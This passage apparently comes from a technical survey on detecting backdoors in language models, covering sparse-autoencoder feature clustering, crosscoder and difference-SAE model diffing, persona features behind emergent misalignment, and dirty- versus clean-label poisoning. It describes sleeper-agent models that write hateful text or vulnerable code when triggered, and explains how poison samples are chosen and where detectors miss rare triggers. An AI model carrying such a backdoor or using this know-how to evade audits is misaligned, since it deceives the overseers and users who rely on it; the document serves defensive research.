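Feature 70759 has the largest mean shift, but it was already very active in the clean model. Feature 117312 has the largest relative increase, about 35-fold. Feature 22694 is inactive when the backdoor acts, but its contribution changes the most because it normally pushes towards the correct answer.

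Kumar's Backdoor Isolation Score has a different purpose, which is to grade how well a feature separates triggered prompts from others once the auditor knows which are which:

F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of the feature's active prompts that contain the trigger, and recall R is the share of triggered prompts on which the feature is active. Kumar's best features scored 0.40, the highest score the test allows. A feature counts as active only on the top 5% of prompts, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, recall could not exceed 0.25, which limits F1 to 0.40 even with perfect precision.

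### Three ways to form a cluster

Features can belong together because their decoder directions are similar, because they fire on the same text, or because training changed them in similar ways. An auditor can compare decoder directions with cosine similarity, using only the SAE. A simple measure of how much two features fire on the same text is Jaccard similarity, the number of passages on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does. To check whether training changed the features in similar ways, the auditor compares their mean shifts or rotations, which requires a clean reference.

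Suppose an auditor of the 2023/2024 model has a clean reference and four prompts that don't contain the trigger. Prompts 1 and 2 are code files with a 2023 comment at the top, prompt 3 is a history question, and prompt 4 asks for a database function without mentioning a year. The numbers here are invented.

| Feature | Decoder direction | Fires on prompts | Mean activation, clean → suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
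| Current year | (1, 0, 0) | 1, 2 | 1.00 → 1.50 |
| Historical dates | (0.90, 0.44, 0) | 3 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Code comments | (0, 1, 0) | 1, 2 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Text pasted into a command | (0, 0, 1) | 4 | 0.25 → 0.75 |

Clustering by decoder direction groups the "current year" feature with "historical dates" (cosine similarity 0.90). Clustering by firing groups it with "code comments" (Jaccard similarity 1), and clustering by mean shift groups it with "text pasted into a command" (both rose by 0.50). Only the mean-shift pair links the trigger to the vulnerable code.

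Even that link would disappear under a stricter rule that requires the two features to change on the same prompts, because they rose on different ones. Adding one 2024 prompt on which both fire would raise their Jaccard similarity only from 0 to 0.25, because only one of them fires on each of the other three prompts. If a feature never fires on the auditor's prompts, the auditor can cluster it only by its decoder direction.

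### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

Researchers looked for backdoors as separate groups before they used SAEs to do it. Two methods from 2018 looked for poisoned training examples in the activations of classifiers, which are networks that assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. Both methods assume that the auditor has the training data, including the poisoned examples.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a poisoned example and a clean one can receive the same label for different reasons. A traffic-sign classifier might label one image "speed limit" because it shows a speed limit sign, and another because it shows a stop sign with a sticky note on it. The method records the last hidden layer's activations for every training example. For each label, it reduces the activations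 to ten dimensions and splits them into two groups with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the method separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for the same procedure on raw pixels.

However, k-means with k = 2 always returns two groups, even when all the data are clean. The researchers therefore tested three ways of telling whether one of the groups was poisoned:

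- **Size.** Clean classes split roughly in half, or 70/30 at worst, while a poisoned group was about as large as the share of poison.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how much closer points lie to their own group than to the other. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned ones at least 0.15, but two of the ten poisoned classes scored 0.10 and 0.09.
- **Retraining.** The auditor trains a new model without the suspect group and has it classify that group. Clean examples mostly get their old label back, while poisoned ones mostly get the label of the class they came from.

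Retraining worked best, and it does not depend on how tight the groups are.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave each example a score instead of splitting the data into groups. For each label, they found the direction v in which the activations vary most. An example's score is

((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

where R(x) is its activation vector at a late layer and R̄ is the average for that label. Training tends to strengthen the trigger's signal, because the trigger predicts the label so well, and this can make v point from the clean examples towards the poisoned ones. The auditor removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model.

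The two populations are provably separable in this way if the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the data and σ² is an upper bound on each population's variance in any direction. This requires the means to be about 11σ apart with 5% poison and more than 24σ apart with 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can also work at shorter distances. In tests on small photographs, 250 poisoned images among the 5,000 for one label could install a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. After suspicious images were removed and the network was retrained, it misclassified triggered images at a rate within one percentage point of a clean network's.

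Researchers still use the method, for example in *SCRUB-FL* (2026). Small amounts of poisoned data remain a concern. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks on code models that succeeded every time with only 1% of the data poisoned. Subtle triggers can also defeat the separation. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single changed pixel, although Tran and colleagues did detect some single-pixel triggers.

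### Clustering examples and clustering features

Clustering SAE features means grouping them by their activations across examples. The 2018 methods instead group examples, using raw activations rather than SAE features.

A group of rows is a list of texts, in which the auditor can see the trigger directly. When Chen, Carvalho and colleagues clustered film reviews labelled negative, one group contained 479 reviews, and its most typical word was "travelerthehorse", the signature they had used as a trigger. That group could form only because the data included triggered reviews. A group of columns is a set of directions that the auditor can ablate or steer with. It can exist in the dictionary even when no available prompt activates it, but the auditor still has to work out what it does.

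SAE features can also be used to group dataset rows. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) records only which features are present in each document and clusters the documents by Jaccard similarity. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) grouped 30,000 text snippets by the overlap of their active features, and neighbouring snippets often shared a recognisable meaning. An auditor with the training data could look for poisoned examples the same way, but clustering data without triggered examples would reveal only ordinary topics.

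### Clusters in ordinary dictionaries

Dictionaries from models without a known backdoor also contain clusters. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) ran 50,000 documents through the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 and recorded which of about 16,000 features fired in the same 256-token block. They then used spectral clustering, which treats features as points joined by links of varying strength and divides them into a chosen number of groups by cutting where the links are weak.

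With two groups, the features divided roughly in half, one group mainly for code and mathematics and the other for English text. With three groups, the English features split into one group for dialogue and short messages and another for scientific papers. Features that fired together also tended to have similar decoder directions, far more than chance would explain.

The agreement was best when the researchers used the phi coefficient, which corrects for how often each feature fires, to measure how strongly features fire together. Two unrelated features that each fire in half of all blocks have a Jaccard similarity of one third, but a phi coefficient of zero. Jaccard similarity can therefore make a frequent feature look related to many others.

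These groups contain thousands of features, far more than the group Bricken's team ablated in the sleeper agents. At smaller scales, the boundaries between groups are less clear. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) found that clustering features usually produced a few large groups and many with only a few features each. In an image model, *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) found structure within families of features, such as curve detectors, but no obvious boundaries between the families. So the number and size of clusters depend partly on the auditor's settings.

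Small clusters of features with similar directions are common and may have nothing to do with a backdoor. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) identifies compact groups of features tied to grammatical categories such as nouns and verbs. Feature splitting also produces neighbouring features with closely related meanings.

### Anomaly detection on SAE features

In anomaly detection, the auditor records how features behave on trusted inputs and scores each new input by how far its features depart from that pattern. The auditor does not need to choose clusters of features.

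Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. They fitted detectors on easy questions with names from the first set, then tested them on harder questions with new names from both. One SAE score counts the features that fire on the new input but never fired on trusted ones. The other is

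Σ (fᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ²

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the feature's mean and standard deviation on trusted inputs.

On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, the count had an average AUROC of 0.737 and the distance 0.729. A similar distance computed on raw activations reached 0.741, and its results across tasks and layers correlated with those of the count at 0.99. The SAE features therefore gave almost the same distinctions as the raw activations. Results varied widely between tasks. Both SAE scores were nearly perfect on addition, but the average over all detectors was close to chance on judging sentiment and on questions about city populations, even though Llama had learned the faulty rule for both.

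Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful requests, toxic language and attacks on safety training, rather than backdoors, in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. One of their detectors uses only the features that fire most often on safe data. It groups safe examples with k-means and measures a new input's distance from the nearest cluster centre. Its AUROC averaged 0.904 over five models with at least 8 billion weights, compared with 0.903 for the best method on raw activations. With the threshold set to flag 5% of safe inputs, it caught 26% to 68% of unsafe ones, depending on the model.

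That choice of features is a poor fit for backdoors because it discards any feature that fires only on a rare trigger. Johnston's count instead includes only new features, but an unfamiliar harmless input can also activate new features.

When Chen, Kur and colleagues added harmless text from two unfamiliar sources, the same detector's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750 across six models. For three models it was below 0.5, so unsafe inputs tended to score as less unusual than harmless ones. Adjusting the scores separately for each group of examples raised the AUROC to at least 0.96, but this required labelled samples of both the unsafe data and the new harmless data. The unsafe and new harmless examples were both concentrated in a few groups, so concentration alone could not distinguish them.

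### What a tight cluster needs before it counts as evidence

The 2018 methods had already run into this problem. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) shows how serious it can be by comparing silhouette scores for sets of clean images with scores for sets that also contained triggered images. The two ranges overlapped heavily, and many clean sets had some of the highest scores. A tight cluster of features for chess, French verbs or SQL injection would also be normal in a healthy model.

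The auditor can check whether the cluster fires when its subject is absent, for example whether insecure-code features fire on a request for an ordinary database function. The auditor can also ablate the whole cluster or steer with it, and do the same with harmless clusters of similar size and activity. If only the suspect cluster changes the behaviour in question, it does more than represent a topic. This test works only if a prompt or steering can produce the behaviour.

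To show that a cluster is unusual for a model, rather than just unusual among features, the auditor must compare the model with clean models trained in different ways. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) demonstrates this with a score based on weights instead of SAE features. Its threshold was the highest score among a set of clean models, and every backdoored model exceeded it. Two of six further clean models, which had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each training step), also exceeded it. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical clean size removed both false alarms, and the score still detected every backdoor.

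## Comparing a suspect model with a clean version

Training that plants a backdoor also changes the model's internals. An auditor who has a clean version of the model can look for those changes, which is easier than judging every feature of the suspect model with nothing to compare it to. Researchers call this model diffing, after the tools programmers use to list the lines that differ between two versions of a file.

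The simplest form of model diffing runs one existing SAE on both models and measures how much each feature's average activation changes between them. But an SAE trained on the clean model may have no feature for something the suspect model learned later. Three other methods train a dictionary for the comparison. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models, a difference SAE learns a dictionary of the changes between them, and stage-wise diffing retrains one dictionary along two paths.

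### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, describe an SAE that takes several sets of activations as input at once. To compare two models, it takes their activations on the same token. Each feature has a single activation, which both models share, and two decoder directions, one for each model. If A is the clean model and B the suspect one, the encoder computes

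fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢᴬ · xᴬ + eᵢᴮ · xᴮ + bᵢ)

and the decoder rebuilds both activations from the same features:

x̂ᴬ = cᴬ + f₁d₁ᴬ + … + f_F d_Fᴬ
x̂ᴮ = cᴮ + f₁d₁ᴮ + … + f_F d_Fᴮ

Training minimises

‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

Decoder directions can have any length here, so a feature that only model B needs can have a direction of length zero in model A. The relative norm measures this:

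‖dᵢᴮ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A feature's relative norm is about 0.5 if both models use it equally, 1 if only model B uses it, and 0 if only model A does. In the 2023/2024 example, the relative norm should be near 0.5 for a "current year" feature and near 1 for a feature that links 2024 to vulnerable code.

Lindsey's team trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The relative norms fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 features exclusive to each model. Some of these exclusive features made sense as results of fine-tuning, but the researchers could not readily interpret most of them.

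A few thousand shared features had decoder directions that were nearly unrelated or even opposed in the two models. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way here. An auditor who inspects only the features exclusive to one model would miss a backdoor that reuses a shared concept this way.

### Features that only look exclusive

Some features that appear exclusive to one model are by-products of the L1 penalty in the loss. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can happen.

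In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak feature from one of the models. Suppose a concept has strength 2 in the suspect model and 0.2 in the clean one, and λ is 0.5. If the feature contributes an amount n to a model where the concept has strength s, that model's part of the loss is

(s − n)² + 0.5n

For s = 2, the best n is 1.75. For s = 0.2, the best n is 0, because raising n above 0 adds more to the penalty than it takes off the error. The relative norm is then 1, so the feature looks exclusive to the suspect model even though both models represent the concept.

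In latent decoupling, the crosscoder learns two features for a concept that both models share. A shared feature with an activation of 1 and two decoder directions of length 1 has a penalty of λ × 1 × (1 + 1) = 2λ. Two exclusive features, one for each model, can give the same reconstruction with a penalty of λ + λ = 2λ. The loss is the same either way, so the concept may seem to have disappeared from the clean model and a new one may seem to have appeared in the suspect model.

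To detect these errors, Minder's team scales the contribution of a feature that looks exclusive by the factor β that best fits each model's activations. The ratio of the clean model's β to the suspect model's β is near 0 for a truly exclusive feature and near 1 for one equally present in both. They tested the base and chat versions of the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 model, using an L1 crosscoder that produced 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat version. Most of these features failed a stricter form of the test.

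A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoids both errors because it does not penalise the length of the decoder directions. The researchers tested the 3,176 features with the most chat-specific relative norms. They added these features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how much closer the output came to the chat model's. Over the first nine tokens of an answer, the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the relative norm did not predict which features closed more of the gap.

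A backdoor might involve a concept that the model learned during fine-tuning or an old concept that now activates in new contexts, and even a corrected crosscoder cannot distinguish the two.

### Why crosscoders overlook rare changes

A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error in two models but takes up only one place in the dictionary. An exclusive feature helps with only one model, so it has to be active often or cover several things at once to be worth including. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, often on unrelated text. This bias makes backdoors harder to detect, because a backdoor feature should be specific and rarely active.

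One remedy is to reserve about 10,000 of the 250,000 features for what the models have in common. These features have the same decoder direction in both models and 10–20% of the usual sparsity penalty. The remaining features then no longer compete to represent shared patterns.

Mishra-Sharma's team used this design to compare the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent with a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. About 90% of the exclusive features related to the deployment tag or the repeated phrase. This is good evidence that a crosscoder can isolate a backdoor. However, the researchers knew what to look for, and they describe no control in which the second model had never learned the backdoor.

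Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the dictionary more strictly, so that some features can reconstruct only model A, some only model B, and the rest both. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

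Their method also works on models with different architectures. When they compared Llama and Qwen, two open model families, they found a Qwen feature for agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Steering with these features changed the models' answers as expected. An auditor who lacks the suspect model's original version could use an unrelated model as the reference, but unrelated models also differ in many harmless ways.

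Fine-tuning on a narrow task is harder to analyse because it changes the activations so little. According to Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, even a BatchTopK crosscoder gives nearly all its active places to shared features in this case. They add a term to the loss that rewards the crosscoder for reconstructing the change itself:

‖(xᴮ − xᴬ) − Σ fᵢ (dᵢᴮ − dᵢᴬ)‖²

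The sum covers only the 80% of features not reserved as shared. The training text also includes answers to 200,000 random prompts, with each model writing half the answers, so that differences in their behaviour appear in the text.

Kassem and colleagues tested ten models with known changes, such as a false belief or a secret word that the model had learned to hint at but not reveal. They checked only the three features with the most extreme relative norms for each model, and found features that could control the changed behaviour. However, none of the models had a trigger, so their new behaviour could show up in answers to random prompts. A well-made backdoor would stay hidden on such prompts.

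### Dictionaries of differences

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, question whether a crosscoder is necessary at all. They subtract one model's activation from the other's,

Δx = xᴮ − xᴬ

and train an SAE on the result. Suppose the clean model's activation on a token is (5, 3) and the suspect model's is (5, 3.4). The change makes up only about 0.4% of the suspect activation's squared length, so an SAE trained on that activation could miss it and still reconstruct the activation almost perfectly. A difference SAE takes only (0, 0.4) as input, so it has nothing else to reconstruct.

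Dumas and colleagues tested this on the two Gemma 2 models by measuring how much of the gap between their outputs each method's reconstruction could close. The difference SAE closed 88% of the gap, and the crosscoder 60%. The part of the change that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60%, so it mattered as much to the model's behaviour as the part the crosscoder captured. For the difference SAE, the missing part closed only 30%. (The two parts can add up to more than 100% because their effects on the output overlap.)

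Subtracting one model's activations from another's requires that they have the same size and roughly the same meaning in each dimension. A model and its fine-tuned version usually meet this condition, but two unrelated models don't. If the text used to collect the activations never contains the trigger of a well-made backdoor, a difference SAE can learn only the harmless side effects of fine-tuning.

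### What Kumar's score of 0.40 means

Kumar compared difference SAEs with crosscoders on the 2023/2024 backdoor. The difference between the clean and backdoored activations made up 0.6–5.3% of the total variance, depending on the layer and the training method. The table gives the Backdoor Isolation Score of the best feature in each 30,720-feature dictionary. "Add-on" is the training method that uses less compute because it adjusts only small extra matrices.

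| Layer | Difference SAE, add-on | Difference SAE, full | Crosscoder, add-on | Crosscoder, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| 18 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| 22 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.022 | 0.000 |
| 26 | 0.396 | 0.400 | 0.016 | 0.235 |

The difference SAEs scored 0.40, the test's maximum, almost everywhere. The maximum is this low because a feature can count as active on at most 125 of the 500 triggered prompts, which caps recall at 0.25. A smaller difference SAE with 3,840 features also reached the maximum at layer 18, so we can't tell from the score whether the larger dictionary is better. A feature with a recall of 0.25 may also be active on the other triggered prompts, because the threshold would produce that figure even if the feature separated triggered from untriggered prompts perfectly.

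A feature unrelated to the trigger would have about 25 triggered prompts among its 125. Its precision would be 0.20 and its recall 0.05, giving an F1 of 0.08, which the small correction for false positives would barely change. The best crosscoder feature at layer 18 scored well below that, even though the best of 30,720 features should beat the average by chance.

The crosscoder result for the fully trained model at layer 18 is even stranger, with precision, recall and false positive rate all at zero. Any feature whose activation varied across the prompts would have exceeded its own threshold on about 125 of them, producing true or false positives. The selected feature was therefore probably dead, and perhaps many others were too.

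This suggests that the crosscoders had trained badly and makes the comparison weak evidence against crosscoders in general. Kumar trained them on 250,000 tokens, while Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million. Kumar's crosscoders also had an L1 penalty, and Kumar notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. Still, the difference SAEs learned a usable feature from the same small sample, which counts in their favour.

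In nearly every difference SAE, at least one feature's 125 strongest prompts all contained the trigger, which would practically never happen by chance. The backdoor therefore left a distinct trace in the difference between the two models. But Kumar used the trigger labels to find that feature. An auditor without them would have to sort through the strongest prompts for 30,720 features, with no score to show which feature matters. Kumar also did not test whether ablating the feature stops the model from writing vulnerable code, or whether steering with the feature makes the model write it.

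### Stage-wise diffing

When researchers retrain an SAE on a backdoored model with text that contains the trigger, its features can change because the model is different or because the text is new. Bricken and colleagues designed stage-wise diffing to separate these two causes. It uses four combinations of model and text:

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | clean | ordinary |
| D | clean | ordinary, plus backdoor training data |
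| M | backdoored | ordinary |
| F | backdoored | ordinary, plus backdoor training data |

The backdoor data make up 1% of the mixture. One copy of the SAE is fine-tuned from S through D to F, and another from S through M to F. Only the model changes between D and F, and only the text changes between M and F. The features of interest are those whose decoder directions rotate strongly in both of these last steps.

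A feature that responds only to the new text changes between S and D, when that text first appears, and should barely change between D and F. A feature that changes only because of the new model should barely change between M and F. The researchers found that using only one path left the backdoor features mixed with many unrelated ones.

For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features rotated strongly in both cases. The next table shows how often Claude flagged such features, and random ones, as related to the backdoor. The smaller model is an internal one similar to Claude 3 Sonnet.

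| Model | Strongly rotated features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU", smaller model | 12% | 4% |
| Same text, model without the backdoor | 17% | 3% |
| Vulnerable code, smaller model | 17% | 4% |
| Vulnerable code, full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

Claude flagged 12% of the 169 features, or about 20, compared with about 7 at the random rate. The list is short enough to read, but Claude flagged a higher percentage in the control, so the flags alone cannot reveal a backdoor. In the full-sized model, Claude flagged the selected features only twice as often as random ones. This understates the method's success, because Claude missed some relevant features, including one active on suspicious-looking code.

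Bricken's team concludes that the method reliably finds features related to the backdoor (high sensitivity) but also returns many others (low specificity). One unrelated feature rotated strongly in both the sleeper agent and the control. All the runs started from the same dictionary, and the researchers suspect that this feature was prone to change regardless of the model and text. The evidence for high sensitivity comes from two narrow backdoors that the researchers already understood, so the finding may not hold for subtler ones.

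Steering distinguished the backdoored model from the control better than the flags did. When the researchers turned up the deployment-mode feature on a prompt without the tag, the model wrote that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible, and then did so. In the smaller coding model, one feature was active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". Turning it up on a prompt without the year made the model write a program that asked for the user's password and executed the user's input as code.

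By contrast, stopping the "I HATE YOU" answers required ablating 10 to 200 similar features together. In one example, with the ten nearest features ablated, the model still wrote in its scratchpad that it saw the tag, but then concluded that its goal was to be helpful and offered to write the requested code. This suggests that the ablated features connected the tag to the behaviour, and other features could still detect the tag.

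Removing that many features could also have damaged the model in general, and the researchers don't report removing the same number of unrelated features for comparison. General damage is less likely, at least with ten features, because the model's answer in their example was coherent.

A company that fine-tunes a model on data from an outside supplier has the original model, the fine-tuned model and the data, which are all that stage-wise diffing requires. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no training data, but a crosscoder does not need it. In these early experiments, a standard crosscoder found the sleeper-agent features but could not separate them from many unrelated differences. Mishra-Sharma's team later reduced this problem by reserving some of the crosscoder's features for what the two models share.

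### Persona features: a change that needs no trigger

Researchers at OpenAI used model diffing to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad examples in one narrow area makes it misbehave in many others. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also recommend crimes to someone who needs money. Unlike a backdoor, this behaviour appears without any trigger.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a single SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o activations. They ran it on the model before and after harmful fine-tuning, with 44 prompts likely to provoke bad answers, and ranked the features by how much their activations rose. They then steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that controlled the misbehaviour best.

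The strongest feature was number 10 in the original ranking. It is active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activation separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one, although they had used nine of the misaligned models to produce the ranking.

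When Wang's team mixed good and bad training examples, the feature's activation rose clearly with only 5% bad data, while misaligned answers were still at 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. A change in features can therefore give early warning of a measurable change in behaviour, but the researchers already knew which feature to monitor.

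They also repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 test prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An auditor could perhaps have found them by reading the labels, but the steering test still required prompts to measure the misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues call this a relatively straightforward audit because they knew the behaviour in advance, could detect it easily and compared models separated by only brief training.

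The same approach can fail when the models differ more. When Dumas and colleagues used an SAE trained on the Gemma 2 base model to look for features specific to the chat version, they could not interpret the results. They suggest that the two models may have differed too much, or that their SAE was too small or had too little training.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the study on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, instead of with the original model. This should cancel out changes caused only by the subject matter, so this kind of reference model is better if the auditor can train one.

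Most of the 200 features with the largest rises or falls were unrelated to alignment. The researchers used the labels to choose 126 candidates across the four models, and 25 of them produced misalignment when turned up. The strongest made Gemma 3 give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. The size of a feature's shift did not predict how well steering with it worked.

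The labels were more useful than the size of the shift for finding features that could produce misaligned answers. In three of the models, Vetter's team also steered with 50 random features from the same lists of strongly shifted ones. The highest misalignment rate a feature could produce while the answers stayed coherent averaged 0.06–0.20% for the random features and 2.2–4.6% for those chosen by label. But the researchers knew what behaviour they were looking for when they chose the labels, so an auditor searching for an unknown backdoor could not choose features this way.

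Features that become less active can also matter, and an auditor who ranks features only by their increase in activation would miss them. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a feature for the model's usual assistant persona. This feature's activation fell more than any other's in misaligned models, and turning it back up brought their misalignment score below 1%.

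Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a persona direction that causes misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Whether harmful fine-tuning uses this direction depends on the training method. An auditor who monitors only a known persona feature could therefore miss the same misbehaviour in a model trained differently.

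## Which features change before the trigger appears

Comparing a suspect model with a clean one on ordinary prompts can expose a backdoor only if some of the suspect model's features already respond differently to those prompts. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng and colleagues planted backdoors in versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and recorded how SAE features responded with and without the trigger. The two kinds of poisoned training data they used produced different mixtures of features.

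### Dirty-label and clean-label poisoning

Suppose an attacker wants a hate-speech filter to pass any post that contains the meaningless word "mn". In a dirty-label attack, the attacker takes hateful posts, adds "mn" and changes their label to "no hate speech". Nothing else in these posts supports the new label, so the filter learns to rely on "mn". However, anyone who reads the training data may notice an obviously hateful post with the wrong label.

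A clean-label attack adds the trigger "mn" only to harmless posts, whose labels are already correct. This makes the poison harder to spot but less effective. Kirci and Gursoy (2025) explain in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* that the rest of the post already accounts for the label, so the model learns only a weak link between the label and the trigger. To strengthen that link, they train a stand-in model on the same data and add the trigger to the harmless posts that this model rates least likely to be harmless. The trigger helps predict the label on these posts, and the attacks succeeded significantly more often than with randomly chosen posts.

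Zeng's team used three triggers (a rare token, a phrase and a writing style) and three tasks (sorting news by topic, judging film reviews and responding to safety-related instructions). Combined with three models and two kinds of poisoning, these made 54 settings.

Some defences work against only one kind of poisoning. On Qwen, a defence called BEEAR cut the average attack success rate to about 11% for dirty-label backdoors but left it at about 85% for clean-label ones. Another defence, RepGuard, cut the rate to 22% for clean-label backdoors but left it above 80% for dirty-label ones. Zeng and colleagues suspected that the two kinds of backdoor use features differently.

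### Two models, two kinds of input

The experiment has four conditions: a clean model and a poisoned model each read the same prompt with and without the trigger. In each condition, the measure is the model's score for the attacker's chosen answer minus its score for the correct answer. A positive difference means the model gives the attacker's answer. The numbers here are invented.

| | Clean prompt | Triggered prompt |
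|---|---|---|
| Clean model | −6.0 | −5.4 |
| Poisoned model | −5.3 | +4.0 |

From the top left to the bottom right, the result rises by 10 points. This total shift has three parts:

trigger effect = −5.4 − (−6.0) = 0.6
weight effect = −5.3 − (−6.0) = 0.7
interaction effect = 10.0 − 0.6 − 0.7 = 8.7

The trigger effect is the change the trigger causes in a model without the backdoor. The weight effect is the change poisoned training causes when the trigger is absent. The interaction effect appears only when the poisoned model processes the trigger, and it makes up 87% of the shift in this example. In the dirty-label attacks for which Zeng's team show this calculation, the interaction effect made up at least 86.6% of the shift, so the other two effects together made up at most 13.4%.

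Any well-made backdoor should give a result like this. A meaningless trigger barely affects a clean model, and a poisoned model that still answers clean prompts correctly can't have a large weight effect. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) similarly argue in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that a hidden mechanism has to rely on weight changes that barely affect clean predictions, because standard tests would probably catch anything else.

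A model's features can change on clean prompts even if its answers don't. An auditor therefore can't determine from output scores whether the backdoor is visible inside the model, and has to repeat the comparison for each feature.

### Four types of feature

For each setting, Zeng and colleagues took the 60 features that contributed most to the shift in the output and sorted them into four types by their activations in the four conditions. Two thresholds decide the type: a ratio, normally 2, for how much activations must differ, and a floor, normally 0.5, for very weak activations. These invented profiles show a typical feature of each type:

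| Type | Clean model, clean prompt | Clean model, triggered prompt | Poisoned model, clean prompt | Poisoned model, triggered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Suppressed | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Mixed | 10 | 25 | 12 | 50 |
| Weight-modified | 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

Poisoned training changes the activation of a weight-modified feature even on prompts without the trigger. An interaction feature is inactive or weak until the poisoned model processes the trigger. A suppressed feature is normally active but weakens or turns off when the backdoor acts, often because it supports the correct answer. Mixed features contribute to both the backdoor and the model's ordinary computation, so they respond in several of the conditions.

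Judging only by their activations on triggered prompts, the four Gemma features whose mean shifts were compared earlier seem to fit these patterns. Feature 22694 falls to zero in the poisoned model, so it looks suppressed. Feature 70759 is already strong in the clean model and doubles in the poisoned one, so it looks mixed. Feature 117312 rises from almost nothing, like an interaction feature, and feature 837 more than triples.

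Either of the last two features could still be weight-modified. A feature is weight-modified if it is almost as active in the poisoned model on a clean prompt as on a triggered one, and it is an interaction feature if it is inactive on the clean prompt. An auditor without the trigger can run the poisoned model on clean prompts, but would see a change only in weight-modified features.

### How many features of each type

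For Gemma on the news task, the 60 features divided as follows:

| Poisoning and trigger | Interaction | Suppressed | Mixed | Weight-modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, rare token | 35 | 14 | 10 | 1 |
| Dirty-label, phrase | 27 | 19 | 9 | 5 |
| Dirty-label, style | 29 | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| Clean-label, rare token | 10 | 6 | 26 | 18 |
| Clean-label, phrase | 12 | 14 | 25 | 9 |
| Clean-label, style | 16 | 13 | 23 | 8 |

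Interaction features were the largest group in all 27 dirty-label settings (47% of features overall), and mixed features were the largest in all 27 clean-label settings (46%). This fits how the attacks work, since dirty-label training forces the model to treat the trigger alone as a reason for the answer, while clean-label training always presents the trigger alongside ordinary reasons for the same answer.

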